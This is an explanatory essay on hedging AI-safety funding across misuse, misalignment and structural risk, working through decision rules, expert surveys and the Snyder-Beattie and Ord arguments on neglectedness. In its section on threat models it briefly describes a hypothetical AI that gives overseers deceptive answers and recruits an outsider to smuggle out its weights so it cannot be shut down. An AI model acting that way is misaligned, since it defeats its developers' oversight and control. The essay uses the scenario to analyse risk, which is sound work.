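# Robustness across threat models as a way of setting priorities in AI safety

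## Three kinds of AI risk and the idea of hedging across them

Robustness across threat models is a principle for setting priorities in AI safety, the field that works to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. People in the field disagree about where the worst harm would come from. Some worry most about terrorists, criminals or hostile states using AI as a weapon. Others worry about AI systems pursuing goals nobody meant to give them, or about AI shifting power and incentives even when every system works as intended. Funders and governments have limited money and skilled people, so they have to choose among these concerns. Those who follow the principle prefer measures that would help whichever concern turns out to be right, much as an investor hedges by holding assets that do tolerably whether prices rise or fall.

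A threat model specifies who or what causes a catastrophe, and by what path. The term comes from computer security, where engineers work out who might attack a system, and how, before deciding what to defend. Naming the attacker, the capability the attacker needs and the steps in between lets people argue about each step and look for the one that is easiest to block, which they can't do with a general claim like "AI could end badly". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) builds its threat models for misuse this way, based on what a system can do, what sort of person would exploit it, and what that person would do next. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work.

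### Misuse, misalignment and structural risk

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. For example, a small group that wants to start an epidemic might have some training in biology, but not enough to complete the laboratory work. If an AI model explained why their cultures kept failing, they could fix the problem and release the pathogen. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to produce, says that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The report adds that it is hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds such people back.

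Misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals its developers and users did not intend, in the worst case by taking power from humans (takeover). Suppose a company relies on an AI system for its research, and training has given the system a goal nobody chose. The system gives false answers that pass its overseers' checks, although it has the information to tell that they are false. Later it recruits an outsider to help smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so that copies can run where the company cannot switch them off. Shah and colleagues use both the deceptive answers and the smuggled weights as examples. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this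 but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously.

Structural risk is harm from how AI changes incentives, power and institutions, with no single culprit or malfunction. The standard example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI gets good enough at sifting sensor data to track submarines and mobile missiles, a state that doesn't want war may start to fear losing its arsenal in a single strike, and in a crisis it may escalate first. AI would then have raised the chance of war even though nobody misused it and no system malfunctioned, and the war itself need not involve AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give this example in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), and they note that its plausibility remains to be seen.

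### Where the division comes from

The threefold division comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay on the national security website Lawfare. At the time, analysts mostly sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Dafoe, who directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, objected that both labels identify only the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that went wrong, and that policy then concentrates on that step too. Their historical example was the European railways of 1914. The trains ran as intended, but on one prominent reading, which historians still debate, their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilization and so helped bring on a war that few wanted.

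They also suggested telling the cases apart by asking whose behavior would have to change to reduce the risk. With misuse, a malicious person's motives or access would have to change. With an accident, it would be an engineer's patience, competence or caution. In a structural case, changing any one person's behavior would leave the risk about the same. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

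Zwetsloot and Dafoe presented structure both as a third kind of risk and as a perspective to bring to accidents and misuse. For example, the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed someone was an accident that also had structural causes. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an overly sensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

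Later authors have mostly turned the perspective into a category. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use takes in scams, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, while malfunctions run from invented facts and faulty code up to loss of control. By systemic risks they mean those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy, and their two chapters on the subject deal with jobs and with people's ability to make their own choices. Nuclear instability, the leading structural example of 2019, has no chapter there. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense again, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

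Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, use four areas of risk, splitting what the 2019 essay called accidents into misalignment and mistakes. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, in a broad sense of "knowingly" that covers learned biases. In a mistake, the system causes harm without the information to foresee it, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance.

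| Threat model | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Bengio and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use | Misuse |
| Misalignment | Part of accidents | Loss of control, under malfunctions | Misalignment |
| Structural risk | Structural perspective | Systemic risks | Structural risks |
| Honest error by the system | Part of accidents | Reliability problems, under malfunctions | Mistakes |

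Shah and colleagues group AI risks into four areas by the kind of remedy they need, but work on only two, misuse and misalignment. They set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should make severe harm from them much less likely. They set structural risks aside because each tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution, which an AI company is poorly placed to supply. They also warn that the areas overlap and do not cover every risk. For example, an AI system that recruits a criminal to steal its weights falls under both misalignment and misuse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists several other ways to divide AI risks, including one that separates decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones.

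### How far informed people disagree

Surveys of informed people do not show that most of the danger clearly lies under any one threat model, which is a reason to hedge across several. An early one, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked 135 researchers to spread their probability over five scenarios and an "other" option. The 75 who replied disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely.

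*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent exercise of this kind, reached no clearer answer. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. They estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe within five years if organizations and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is a far lower bar than human extinction. The average estimate was 21.0 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, a misuse category, and 18.0 percent for power centralization and 16.6 percent for competition between developers or states, which are both structural risks. The 95 percent confidence intervals around these averages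 are about ten points wide and overlap heavily. The estimate for misalignment was similar, at about 17 percent, and fell to 9 percent if organizations make pragmatic efforts to reduce it.

The top score, 21.5 percent, went to "dangerous capabilities". Saeri and colleagues define this risk to include harm from malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure, so its ranking doesn't settle which threat model to fear. No majority view lies behind the averages either. When the researchers asked the panel for its top three concerns, weapons and cyberattacks led with only 26.8 percent, followed by power centralization with 23.5 percent, according to *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) in the Australian trade publication IDM.

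Other groups order the risks differently. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) considered an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. They most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as the causes. Deliberate weaponization was in a lower tier, with transport accidents. The low threshold probably explains some of this, since a grid failure can kill 50 people far more easily than a million. On structural risk, the median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

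The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed people on AI and US national security between April and July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) reports that 72 percent of respondents placed misuse by adversaries among the top three threats. A question about threats to a country invites answers about that country's enemies, so this figure is weak evidence about AI risk in general. It does suggest that the ranking depends heavily on who answers and what they think they are protecting. One respondent to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts ("P(doom)" is slang for one's probability of an AI catastrophe), said the most pressing risk was not "evil AI destroying humanity" but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another complained that people trace catastrophe to rogue AI when they should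 look to structural harms that accumulate slowly.

Language models agree with one another about existential risk from AI much more than people do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered one survey question about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power by humanity. The median answer was 10 percent, and almost every model named loss of control as the most likely cause. This should not change anyone's estimate of the risk much, because the models learned from heavily overlapping text, which makes their agreement much weaker evidence than 241 separate opinions would be.

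### The heuristic

A prioritization heuristic is a rule for deciding how to spend limited money and talent without doing the full calculation. For the full calculation, Saeri and colleagues point to ISO 31000, an international risk management standard that recommends ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood, then dividing effort in proportion to expected harm. But experts cannot agree on the likelihoods.

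The disagreement matters because the remedies differ so much. Against misuse, a developer can vet users and block dangerous requests. Against misalignment, researchers work on better ways to train and supervise AI systems. Guardrails on AI models may not be enough when the risk comes from competition between companies or countries. For these risks, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a companion page to the Delphi study, also suggests competition policy, labor protections and new governance arrangements. A funder who thinks misalignment accounts for 70 percent of the danger might pay for research on supervising AI, while one who puts it at 10 percent and thinks most of the danger is structural might pay for work on treaties and competition law. Each would consider much of the other's budget wasted.

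Two terms help describe such a dispute. A crux is an unsettled question whose answer would change what one ought to do. Whether training tends to leave AI systems with hidden goals is probably a crux for these funders, because if they came to agree on it, at least one of them would have to move money. Marginal value is the good that the next dollar or researcher would do, given what others are already spending. It depends on more than the size of a risk. A new grant may do more good against a small danger that nobody is working on than against the largest one, if governments have already funded everything useful that anyone can think of there.

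The heuristic for allocating the next dollar or researcher is to prefer measures that would help under misuse, misalignment and structural risk alike over those that would help under only one of them. A robust intervention gives a worthwhile benefit under several threat models, and a targeted intervention aims at a single one. The usual candidates for robust interventions are defenses against pandemics, more secure computer systems in power grids and hospitals, and societal resilience, the ability of a society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to a shock. Bengio and colleagues argue that, whoever or whatever is to blame, societies need resilience because other safeguards have limits and will probably fail to prevent some AI-related incidents.

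Supporters consider the heuristic prudent because informed people disagree deeply about the threat, and a robust measure does some good whoever is right. Critics object that a funder who always looks for common ground can avoid working out which threat matters most, and may pass over the measure that would do the most about it.

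## What it means to call an intervention robust

People use "robust" for at least five different claims about an intervention, and these can lead to different choices even when everyone agrees on the numbers. For example, two funders may both prefer measures that are robust across misalignment, misuse and structural risk, but make different grants. One may mean that a measure beats every alternative under each threat model, and the other that it does at least a little good under each.

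### One grant and three candidates

Suppose a funder can make one grant and has three candidates. Alignment research targets misalignment, safeguards target misuse, and the third candidate is a robust measure. For simplicity, suppose also that exactly one of three threat models will turn out to be real, and that the funder can put a number on the good each grant would do in each case. The funder gives misalignment a probability of 0.7, misuse 0.2 and structural risk 0.1. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

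| Measure | Misalignment (0.7) | Misuse (0.2) | Structural risk (0.1) | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 10 | 0 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 | 6 |
| Misuse safeguards | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 10 |
| Robust measure | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 7 |

Expected value is the average benefit, weighted by probability. For the robust measure it is 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.0, and for alignment research it is 0.7 × 10 = 7.0, so a funder who maximizes expected value pays for alignment research. The robust measure's 3.0 already includes 0.9 from its benefits under misuse and structural risk, with no bonus for the benefits being spread across threat models.

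### Five claims

The strongest claim is dominance, which means that a measure does better than every rival under every threat model. A funder can choose such a measure without estimating how likely each threat model is, because it has the highest expected value whatever the probabilities are. No measure in the table is dominant, since the robust measure would have to yield more than 10 under misalignment and more than 6 under misuse. It is usually hard for a measure meant to help under every threat model to outperform specialized ones under the threat models they target.

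A much weaker claim is that a measure does some good under every threat model. Only the robust measure passes this test, but a measure yielding 0.1 in all three columns would pass too, with an expected value of 0.1. The test compares a grant with doing nothing, but the funder has to compare it with other grants. The "no-regret" measures of climate policy pass a similar test, since their benefits exceed their costs however the climate changes. The name "no-regret" can mislead, because a measure can do good in every case and still do much less good than the best alternative.

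Maximin is the rule of choosing the measure whose worst case is best. It comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, and Sniedovich traces it in *Wald's Mighty Maximin* to the beginnings of statistical decision theory in the 1940s. The worst case is 0 for alignment research and for misuse safeguards but 3 for the robust measure, so maximin favors the robust measure. The rule ignores probabilities, so a funder who follows it would make the same choice even if misalignment were 99 percent likely. The choice would also be the same if alignment research yielded 1,000 under misalignment instead of 10. Maximin may be sensible when the worst case is ruin and the funder knows nothing about the odds, but here the worst case for alignment research is only that the grant does no good.

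Minimax regret, which goes back to Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, also does without probabilities. Regret is the gap between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded, once the true situation is known. In symbols, for a measure $j$ and a future $f$ (here, a threat model):

$$\text{Regret}(j,f)=\max_{j'}\,\text{Performance}(j',f)-\text{Performance}(j,f)$$

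where $j'$ runs through all the measures on offer. If misalignment is the real threat, the best grant yields 10, so the regret is 0 for alignment research, 10 for misuse safeguards and 7 for the robust measure. If it is misuse, the best grant yields 6, and the regrets are 6, 0 and 3. If it is structural risk, they are 3, 3 and 0. The largest regret is therefore 6 for alignment research, 10 for misuse safeguards and 7 for the robust measure. A funder who wants the smallest possible maximum regret chooses alignment research.

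The two best-known rules for choosing without probabilities therefore give opposite answers, and a "robust" measure isn't necessarily a low-regret choice. It protects the funder against achieving nothing, but the funder may miss a much larger benefit by choosing it.

Oddly, the regret rule's choice can also depend on options nobody wants. Suppose there is a fourth candidate, work on treaties, which yields 0, 0 and 8. Its expected value is only 0.8 and its largest regret is 10, so the funder has no reason to choose it under either rule. But it raises the best attainable benefit under structural risk to 8, which raises the largest regret of alignment research from 6 to 8. The robust measure's largest regret stays at 7, so the regret rule now selects it, although neither leading candidate has changed. Expected value and maximin don't have this problem.

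### Good enough across many futures

The fifth claim is that a measure performs acceptably across a wide range of futures. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) built a method on this idea, called robust decision making, at RAND, an American research institute. They designed it for deep uncertainty, where analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, how the world works, how likely the possible outcomes are, or how to value them. Disagreement about AI risk seems to fit this description well.

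In this method, a computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining one guess about how the world works with one strategy that people might adopt. Analysts look for a strategy with small regret across most futures. They then search for futures in which that strategy fails, and either revise it or add new options, often by letting the strategy change as information comes in. They end up with a strategy and an explicit account of the situations in which it would do badly.

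An early application by Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology and a combination of the two. They used 1,611 sets of assumptions to represent all the plausible ones. The combined policy did better than the tax alone when it was at least moderately likely both that climate damage would be severe and that the economy departs from textbook assumptions about learning and returns to scale. Policymakers could therefore see which beliefs would justify the combined policy without having to agree on those beliefs.

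Lempert and colleagues built on Savage's rule but were wary of its defects. In a group, for example, a view counts equally whether one person or everyone holds it, and people can manipulate the result by lying about how seriously they take a given future. They also said some people should not want robustness, such as an entrepreneur who is willing to risk a lot for great wealth and so cares most about the few scenarios with huge gains. A funder who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain by default may be in a similar position, since a small improvement under every threat model wouldn't be enough.

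In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) describe the general rule, robust satisficing, as deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that produces it in the widest set of circumstances. The choice then depends on what counts as good enough. If the minimum acceptable benefit is 2, the robust measure meets it under all three threat models and each targeted measure meets it under one. If the minimum is 4, the robust measure doesn't meet it under any of them.

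Lempert and colleagues set the bar by regret, which can be absolute or relative. With a limit of 6 on absolute regret, only alignment research passes under all three threat models. Relative regret divides the regret by the best benefit attainable, because people mind a $100 shortfall more when the best strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1,000,000. By relative regret, alignment research loses all of the attainable benefit under misuse and under structural risk, while the robust measure never loses more than 70 percent, so the robust measure comes out ahead again.

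Measures of robustness can also disagree on real problems. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) presents a framework to explain why they can rank the same options differently, and tests it on cases in Australia, Italy and the Netherlands. *How robust is a robust policy?* uses five measures to design a policy for Europe's transition to sustainable energy, finds that each stresses a different aspect of robustness, and recommends using several. A funder who calls a grant robust should therefore say by which standard, and preferably check whether it is also robust by others.

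### Whether the probabilities come back in

Philosophers have raised the deeper problem that "a wide range of futures" implies some ranges are wider than others, so someone has to count or weigh futures, which looks a lot like assigning probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, point out that an early version of the rule was equivalent to treating all outcomes as equally likely and scoring each one 1 if satisfactory and 0 if not. The charge is that people who say they have no probabilities are using equal ones without admitting it.

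One response is to count opinions about the probabilities instead of futures. Each possible way of dividing 100 percent among the three threat models counts as one voter, and all voters have equal weight. If each voter votes only for the grant with the highest expected value on its own probabilities, alignment research gets 47.5 percent of the votes, the robust measure 30 percent and misuse safeguards 22.5 percent. If voters may instead approve every grant with an expected value of at least 3, all of them approve the robust measure, 49 percent approve alignment research and 25 percent approve misuse safeguards. The robust measure is therefore acceptable to the most voters, although more voters rank alignment research first.

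Mogensen and Thorstad see avoiding vote-splitting as a reason to prefer approval voting. If the funder divides alignment research into two nearly identical programs, each gets about 24 percent of the votes in the ordinary election, and the robust measure wins with 30 percent. Nothing important has changed, since how the options are divided is largely arbitrary. Approval voting with a fixed bar prevents this. It can still happen if the bar depends on regret, because new options change the regrets, so Mogensen and Thorstad reject the usual regret-based standard.

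They add that whether an event counts as a catastrophe shouldn't depend on whether it was avoidable. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nothing could have stopped it.

The funder still has to choose where to set a fixed bar, and with a bar of 4 instead of 3 the robust measure gets no votes. Weighting the voters equally is also a problem. If the funder thinks of the voters as rival guesses at the true probabilities, each equally likely to be correct, then averaging them gives each threat model a probability of one third. Alignment research then has an expected value of 3.33 against 3.0 for the robust measure, so the funder ends up maximizing expected value and choosing alignment research again. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that one can avoid this by denying that any single set of probabilities is correct, because the evidence is too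 vague to support one. They aren't sure how persuasive people will find this, and they consider the objection harder to escape when one counts futures directly, because exactly one future will happen.

The claim that robust measures let a funder ignore probabilities is therefore too strong. A funder with rough probabilities can use them, and should at least know how much they would have to change to alter the decision.

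### Broad, general-purpose and robust

People often use "robust" and "broad" interchangeably. Nick Beckstead introduced the contrast between broad and targeted interventions in his 2013 doctoral thesis to compare ways of improving the far future. Broad interventions rely on unforeseeable ripple effects, while targeted (or narrow) ones aim at specific effects or a small class of them. *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that this contrast combines the number of causal steps between an intervention and its effect with the number of causal paths. Promoting peace could reduce the risk of human extinction along many paths, each with many steps, while giving out mosquito nets saves lives along one path with few steps. Some people therefore call interventions direct or indirect according to the number of steps, and narrow or broad according to the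 number of paths.

Robustness depends on the range of threat models under which an intervention helps, so an intervention with many paths to impact isn't robust if they all address the same threat. Training more alignment researchers has several paths, since some would publish, some would advise governments and some would join AI companies, but nearly all of the benefit comes if misalignment is the threat. A backup control system for a power grid has one path, keeping the power on, but it can help whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI system. Having many paths doesn't guarantee robustness either, because some may be harmful. Faster scientific progress could help some people develop vaccines and others develop weapons.

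The argument for broad interventions also differs from the argument for robust ones. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads a novel about telephones and wants people to have good long-distance communication one day. Drafting telephone designs would be pointless, and teaching or defending science against its opponents would make more sense. This argument assumes that people don't know what will matter, while the case for hedging across threat models assumes that they can list the main threats but disagree about how likely each one is.

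The philosopher Toby Ord replies that most of the risk of human extinction now comes from technologies developed since about the mid-20th century, which people can identify and work on directly. He adds that broad interventions already receive tens of thousands of times more funding than narrow ones, so an extra dollar probably does more good if spent on a narrow one. The same argument could apply to a robust measure if governments already pay for most of what it would provide.

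"General-purpose" means useful for many tasks, whether or not they improve safety. A general-purpose AI model can help both a hospital's security team and the people trying to break into its computers. In machine learning, "robustness" is a property of the AI model itself rather than of an intervention. For example, in the documentation of Holistic AI, a software library for assessing AI systems, a model is more robust the more it stays correct when someone alters its inputs to fool it. Work on this kind of robustness may well be a targeted intervention. Making a chatbot harder to trick into giving weapons advice, for instance, mostly reduces misuse.

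### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

None of this yet gives a funder with usable probabilities a reason to pick the robust measure when its expected value is less than half that of alignment research. The best-known defense of a choice like that comes from Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organization that researches where donations do the most good. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he contrasts two ways of deciding. In sequence thinking, one uses a single model of the world, breaks the decision into questions, takes a best guess on each and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, one looks at the decision from several perspectives and weighs their conclusions, limiting the weight of any perspective that is very uncertain.

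His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonization more likely. A sequence thinker might discount the space charity's estimated benefit by 95 percent for speculative numbers, then by 75, 80 and 95 percent for other doubts. That leaves one eight-thousandth of the original figure, but the space charity may still come out ahead because that figure was so enormous. A cluster thinker counts the calculation as one weak point in the space charity's favor and prefers the vaccination charity, which has the better organization, the support of experts and the better track record of similar charities.

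By robustness, Karnofsky means roughly the chance that a view would stay the same if he learned more or thought better. Unlike the other senses, this one applies to beliefs rather than measures, but it bears on the choice between measures. The funder's 0.7 and 10 are both guesses, and the case for alignment research depends on their product. Karnofsky argues that chains of guesses tend to err in one direction, because people overlook conditions that must hold and overestimate the probabilities of the ones they list. He also argues that successful forecasters combine several models and avoid letting an uncertain one dominate, and that experts and past experience are often good guides to considerations one hasn't thought of.

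Suppose, as a crude version of this, that the funder caps each estimated benefit in the table at 4 (the number is not Karnofsky's). The expected value of alignment research then falls to 2.8, below the robust measure's 3.0.

Karnofsky considers sequence thinking and cluster thinking approximations of an ideal way of reasoning, which he thinks would itself limit the influence of very uncertain arguments. He doesn't claim that expected value is the wrong goal. He recommends sequence thinking for generating and testing ideas, because it makes assumptions explicit, and cluster thinking for the final choice.

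Robert Wiblin objected in the comments on the GiveWell post that cluster thinking can ignore scale. Suppose a space charity scores 5 out of 5 for potential impact when people believe the solar system is all there is. Astronomers then discover 100 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each. There is now vastly more to gain, but the score is still 5 and the decision doesn't change. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking improves the typical outcome but may lower the average one, because it fails when the most is at stake. In the misalignment example, that would mean missing the benefit of 10 in the world where misalignment is real.

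Karnofsky disagreed that his approach sacrifices the average. He wrote that an ideal reasoner might also leave the decision unchanged after such a discovery, and that sequence thinking can lead to choices that are clearly irrational, not merely unlucky. In reply to Beckstead, he clarified that a moderately certain argument can matter a lot if the stakes are high, and that only extraordinarily uncertain arguments must have little influence.

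Wiblin's objection seems strongest when the high estimate rests on good evidence. If the funder has studied misalignment closely and the figures of 0.7 and 10 have held up, capping the benefit at 4 discards information. In the same comments, Owen Cotton-Barratt raised another difficulty, which is that when two models give radically different answers with similar confidence, one of them is probably badly wrong and the truth probably isn't in the middle. This suggests re-examining the models, which for AI risk would mean trying to settle a crux.

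Cluster thinking doesn't automatically favor measures that help under every threat model. The robust measure's three 3s are also estimates, and people can easily claim that something helps against everything. If the robust measure's benefit under structural risk depends on a long chain of guesses, a cluster thinker should discount that benefit as heavily as the 10 for alignment research. The robust measure deserves extra weight when the evidence for its modest benefits is better than the evidence for the targeted measure's larger benefit, and funders have to check this separately for each measure.

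## Robust or targeted when one threat model dominates

A funder with usable estimates can work out how much breadth is worth. Suppose a robust measure and a targeted one cost the same. The robust measure cuts the risk under every threat model by the same fraction, *r*. The targeted measure cuts only the risk under the dominant threat model, meaning the one that holds most of the total probability of catastrophe on the funder's view, by a fraction *t*. If the total risk is *R* and the dominant threat model's share of it is *s*, the robust measure removes *rR* and the targeted measure removes *tsR*. The robust measure therefore does more only if

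$$\frac{t}{r}<\frac{1}{s}$$

The total risk cancels out, so two funders who estimate it at 2 percent and 40 percent should still make the same choice if they agree on *s*, *r* and *t*.

For example, suppose the total risk is 20 percent and the robust measure cuts the risk from every threat model by a tenth, which removes 2 percentage points. If the dominant threat model accounts for half the risk, a targeted measure has to cut that half by more than a fifth to do better. If it accounts for nine-tenths, the targeted measure has to cut that share by more than a ninth.

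| Dominant share *s* | A robust measure wins if *t/r* is below | A measure that does nothing about the dominant threat wins only if it cuts the other risks by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | *t* |
| 71% | 1.4 | 2.4*t* |
| 90% | 1.1 | 9*t* |

In the earlier example with three grants, *s* was 0.7, so the break-even ratio was about 1.4. Alignment research did 3.3 times as much good under misalignment as the robust measure, well above that ratio, so it was clearly the better choice.

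The last column of the table drops the assumption that a robust measure cuts every risk equally, which is generous to most real ones. If the measure cuts the dominant risk by $r_d$ and the rest by $r_o$, it wins when

$$r_d+\frac{1-s}{s}\,r_o>t$$

When *s* is 90 percent, the fraction in front of $r_o$ is one-ninth. Most of what a robust measure can achieve then comes from its effect on the dominant threat, so a funder should check that effect most carefully.

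### When the risks can be added

The rule adds the risks under each threat model, which is valid only if the funder counts each possible catastrophe once. If an AI system takes power by releasing an engineered virus, the funder can count it under misalignment or biology, but not both.

Risk factors make this mistake easy. In 80,000 Hours' 2020 interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord uses the term for things that raise the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or the permanent loss of humanity's potential) without necessarily causing one themselves. He guesses that removing any chance of war between great powers would remove about a tenth of this century's total existential risk, which he puts at one in six, so war contributes about one in 60. He points out that such contributions overlap and needn't add up to the total, because removing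 one factor changes how much good it does to remove another. A funder who listed war alongside AI and pandemics would count some AI disasters twice, once under AI and once under war. The total would be too high and *s* too low, which would make robust measures look better than they are.

Separate risks also overlap if they are large, because humanity can go extinct only once. Adding them therefore overstates the total. Two independent risks of 50 percent combine to 75 percent, not 100. The error is negligible for risks of a percent or two, but it matters for some of the numbers people use for AI.

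### Snyder-Beattie's case for biology

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, then head of the biosecurity program at Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, told the career advice organization 80,000 Hours why he works on biological catastrophes rather than AI. He put the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1 to 3 percent. He used 30 percent for AI to illustrate what someone might believe, not as his own estimate.

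If these are the only risks, AI's share of the total is 91 to 97 percent, and 1/*s* is between 1.03 and 1.10. Suppose a measure cuts both risks by a tenth. It removes 3 percentage points of AI risk and 0.1 to 0.3 points of biological risk, so the reduction in biological risk adds 3 to 10 percent to its value. If the two risks are independent, allowing for their overlap lowers this to about 2.5 to 7.5 percent. A targeted measure that is 11 percent better against AI risk would therefore beat the robust one.

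Robustness therefore adds little to the case for biosecurity at these numbers, and Snyder-Beattie didn't rely on it. He agreed that AI and biological risks are connected, which the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, had expected to be his argument, but he argued instead that work on biology is more neglected and more tractable (more progress per unit of effort). He counted fewer than 100 people working full-time on strategies that would cover the worst biological scenarios, and only three or four in most parts of the field. He thought his team had a plan that could cut the risk substantially, but it was much less clear to him that work on AI would succeed.

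He also said that biology is probably within an order of magnitude of AI in importance. That is true at the top of his range, since 3 percent is a tenth of 30 percent, but at 1 percent the gap is thirtyfold. Tractability and neglectedness together therefore have to make up a factor of 10 to 30.

Biological risk may be more tractable than AI risk, which could make up for much of the difference in their size. According to Wiblin's introduction, Snyder-Beattie's team thinks its plan could at least halve the biological risk, which would remove 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. To match that, the same people and money would have to cut a 30 percent AI risk by about 1.7 to 5 percent of its current level. The team's estimate is optimistic, because much of the plan exists only on paper and some parts had nobody working on them full-time, as Snyder-Beattie acknowledged. He was also using the interview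 to recruit. But even if the plan did only a quarter as well as his team hopes, AI work would have to cut its risk by 0.4 to 1.3 percent to match it, and it isn't obvious that the next few dozen people in AI safety would manage that.

He added that in AI it is often unclear whether a project does more good than harm, which lowers the expected *t*. If a project has a three in four chance of cutting AI risk by 10 percent and a one in four chance of raising it by 10 percent, its expected cut is only 5 percent. Physical protection against disease seems less likely to backfire, but some kinds of work on any threat model have this advantage, and it has little to do with breadth.

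### Crowded fields and neglected ones

Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. The first people in a field usually take the best projects, so the hundredth person achieves less than the first. A simple model is that each doubling of effort reduces the risk by the same amount. The value of one more person is then proportional to the size of the risk times its tractability, divided by the number of people already working on it.

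If 100 people work on the worst biological risks and both problems are equally tractable, this model implies that the next person does more good in biology once more than 1,000 people work on AI risk, assuming biological risk is a tenth as large. If it is a thirtieth as large, the threshold is 3,000. Below these thresholds, Snyder-Beattie also needs his claim about tractability to favor biology. He counts fewer than 100 people in biology, so the true thresholds are somewhat lower.

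Crowding can also make a robust measure the better choice. Suppose the dominant threat model holds 71 percent of the risk and targeted work is at first three times as effective against it as a robust measure, well above the break-even ratio of 1.4. If spending on the targeted work slightly more than doubles while nobody adds to the robust measure, the ratio falls to 1.4. Beyond that point the robust measure is better, even if nobody has changed their mind about which threat is worst.

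Ord uses the same reasoning to favor targeted work. Broad work gets tens of thousands of times as much funding as narrow work, and *Broad vs. narrow interventions* reports that he thinks this gap should settle the choice even for people who reasonably disagree about the merits of the two approaches. On the doubling model, if broad work has 10,000 times the funding, it has to be 10,000 times better at equal funding to be worth the next dollar. Breadth can't provide that advantage, because it multiplies the benefit by at most 1/*s*, which is less than 2 when one threat model holds more than half the risk.

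He told 80,000 Hours that thinking in terms of risk factors was therefore dangerous, though he had done much to make the idea precise. Almost anything people already value, such as better education, might lower existential risk a little, so those who care most about the risk may leave specific, neglected projects for generic work that everyone already considers important. But he also thought the opposite mistake was common. People who care about existential risk tend to admire someone who works on asteroids and ignore someone who works on relations between China and the United States, although he puts the asteroid risk far below 1 percent a century and the contribution of great-power war above 1 percent.

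His argument from funding has little force against a measure that would help under several threat models but employs only a handful of people. Snyder-Beattie and Ord both reason from neglectedness, but they reach different recommendations because Snyder-Beattie compares biology with AI, while Ord compares general social improvement with work on particular risks. A funder considering a robust measure has to find out how much others already spend on that measure, since the budget of the wider category, such as public health, may be a poor guide.

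### When a few projects do most of the good

Ord also thinks some opportunities within a field are a hundred times better than others. He compares whole problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, then considers a particular person's opportunities and skills, and multiplies all of these together. If he is right about how much opportunities differ, the choice of project matters far more than a bonus of 3, 10 or even 100 percent for breadth.

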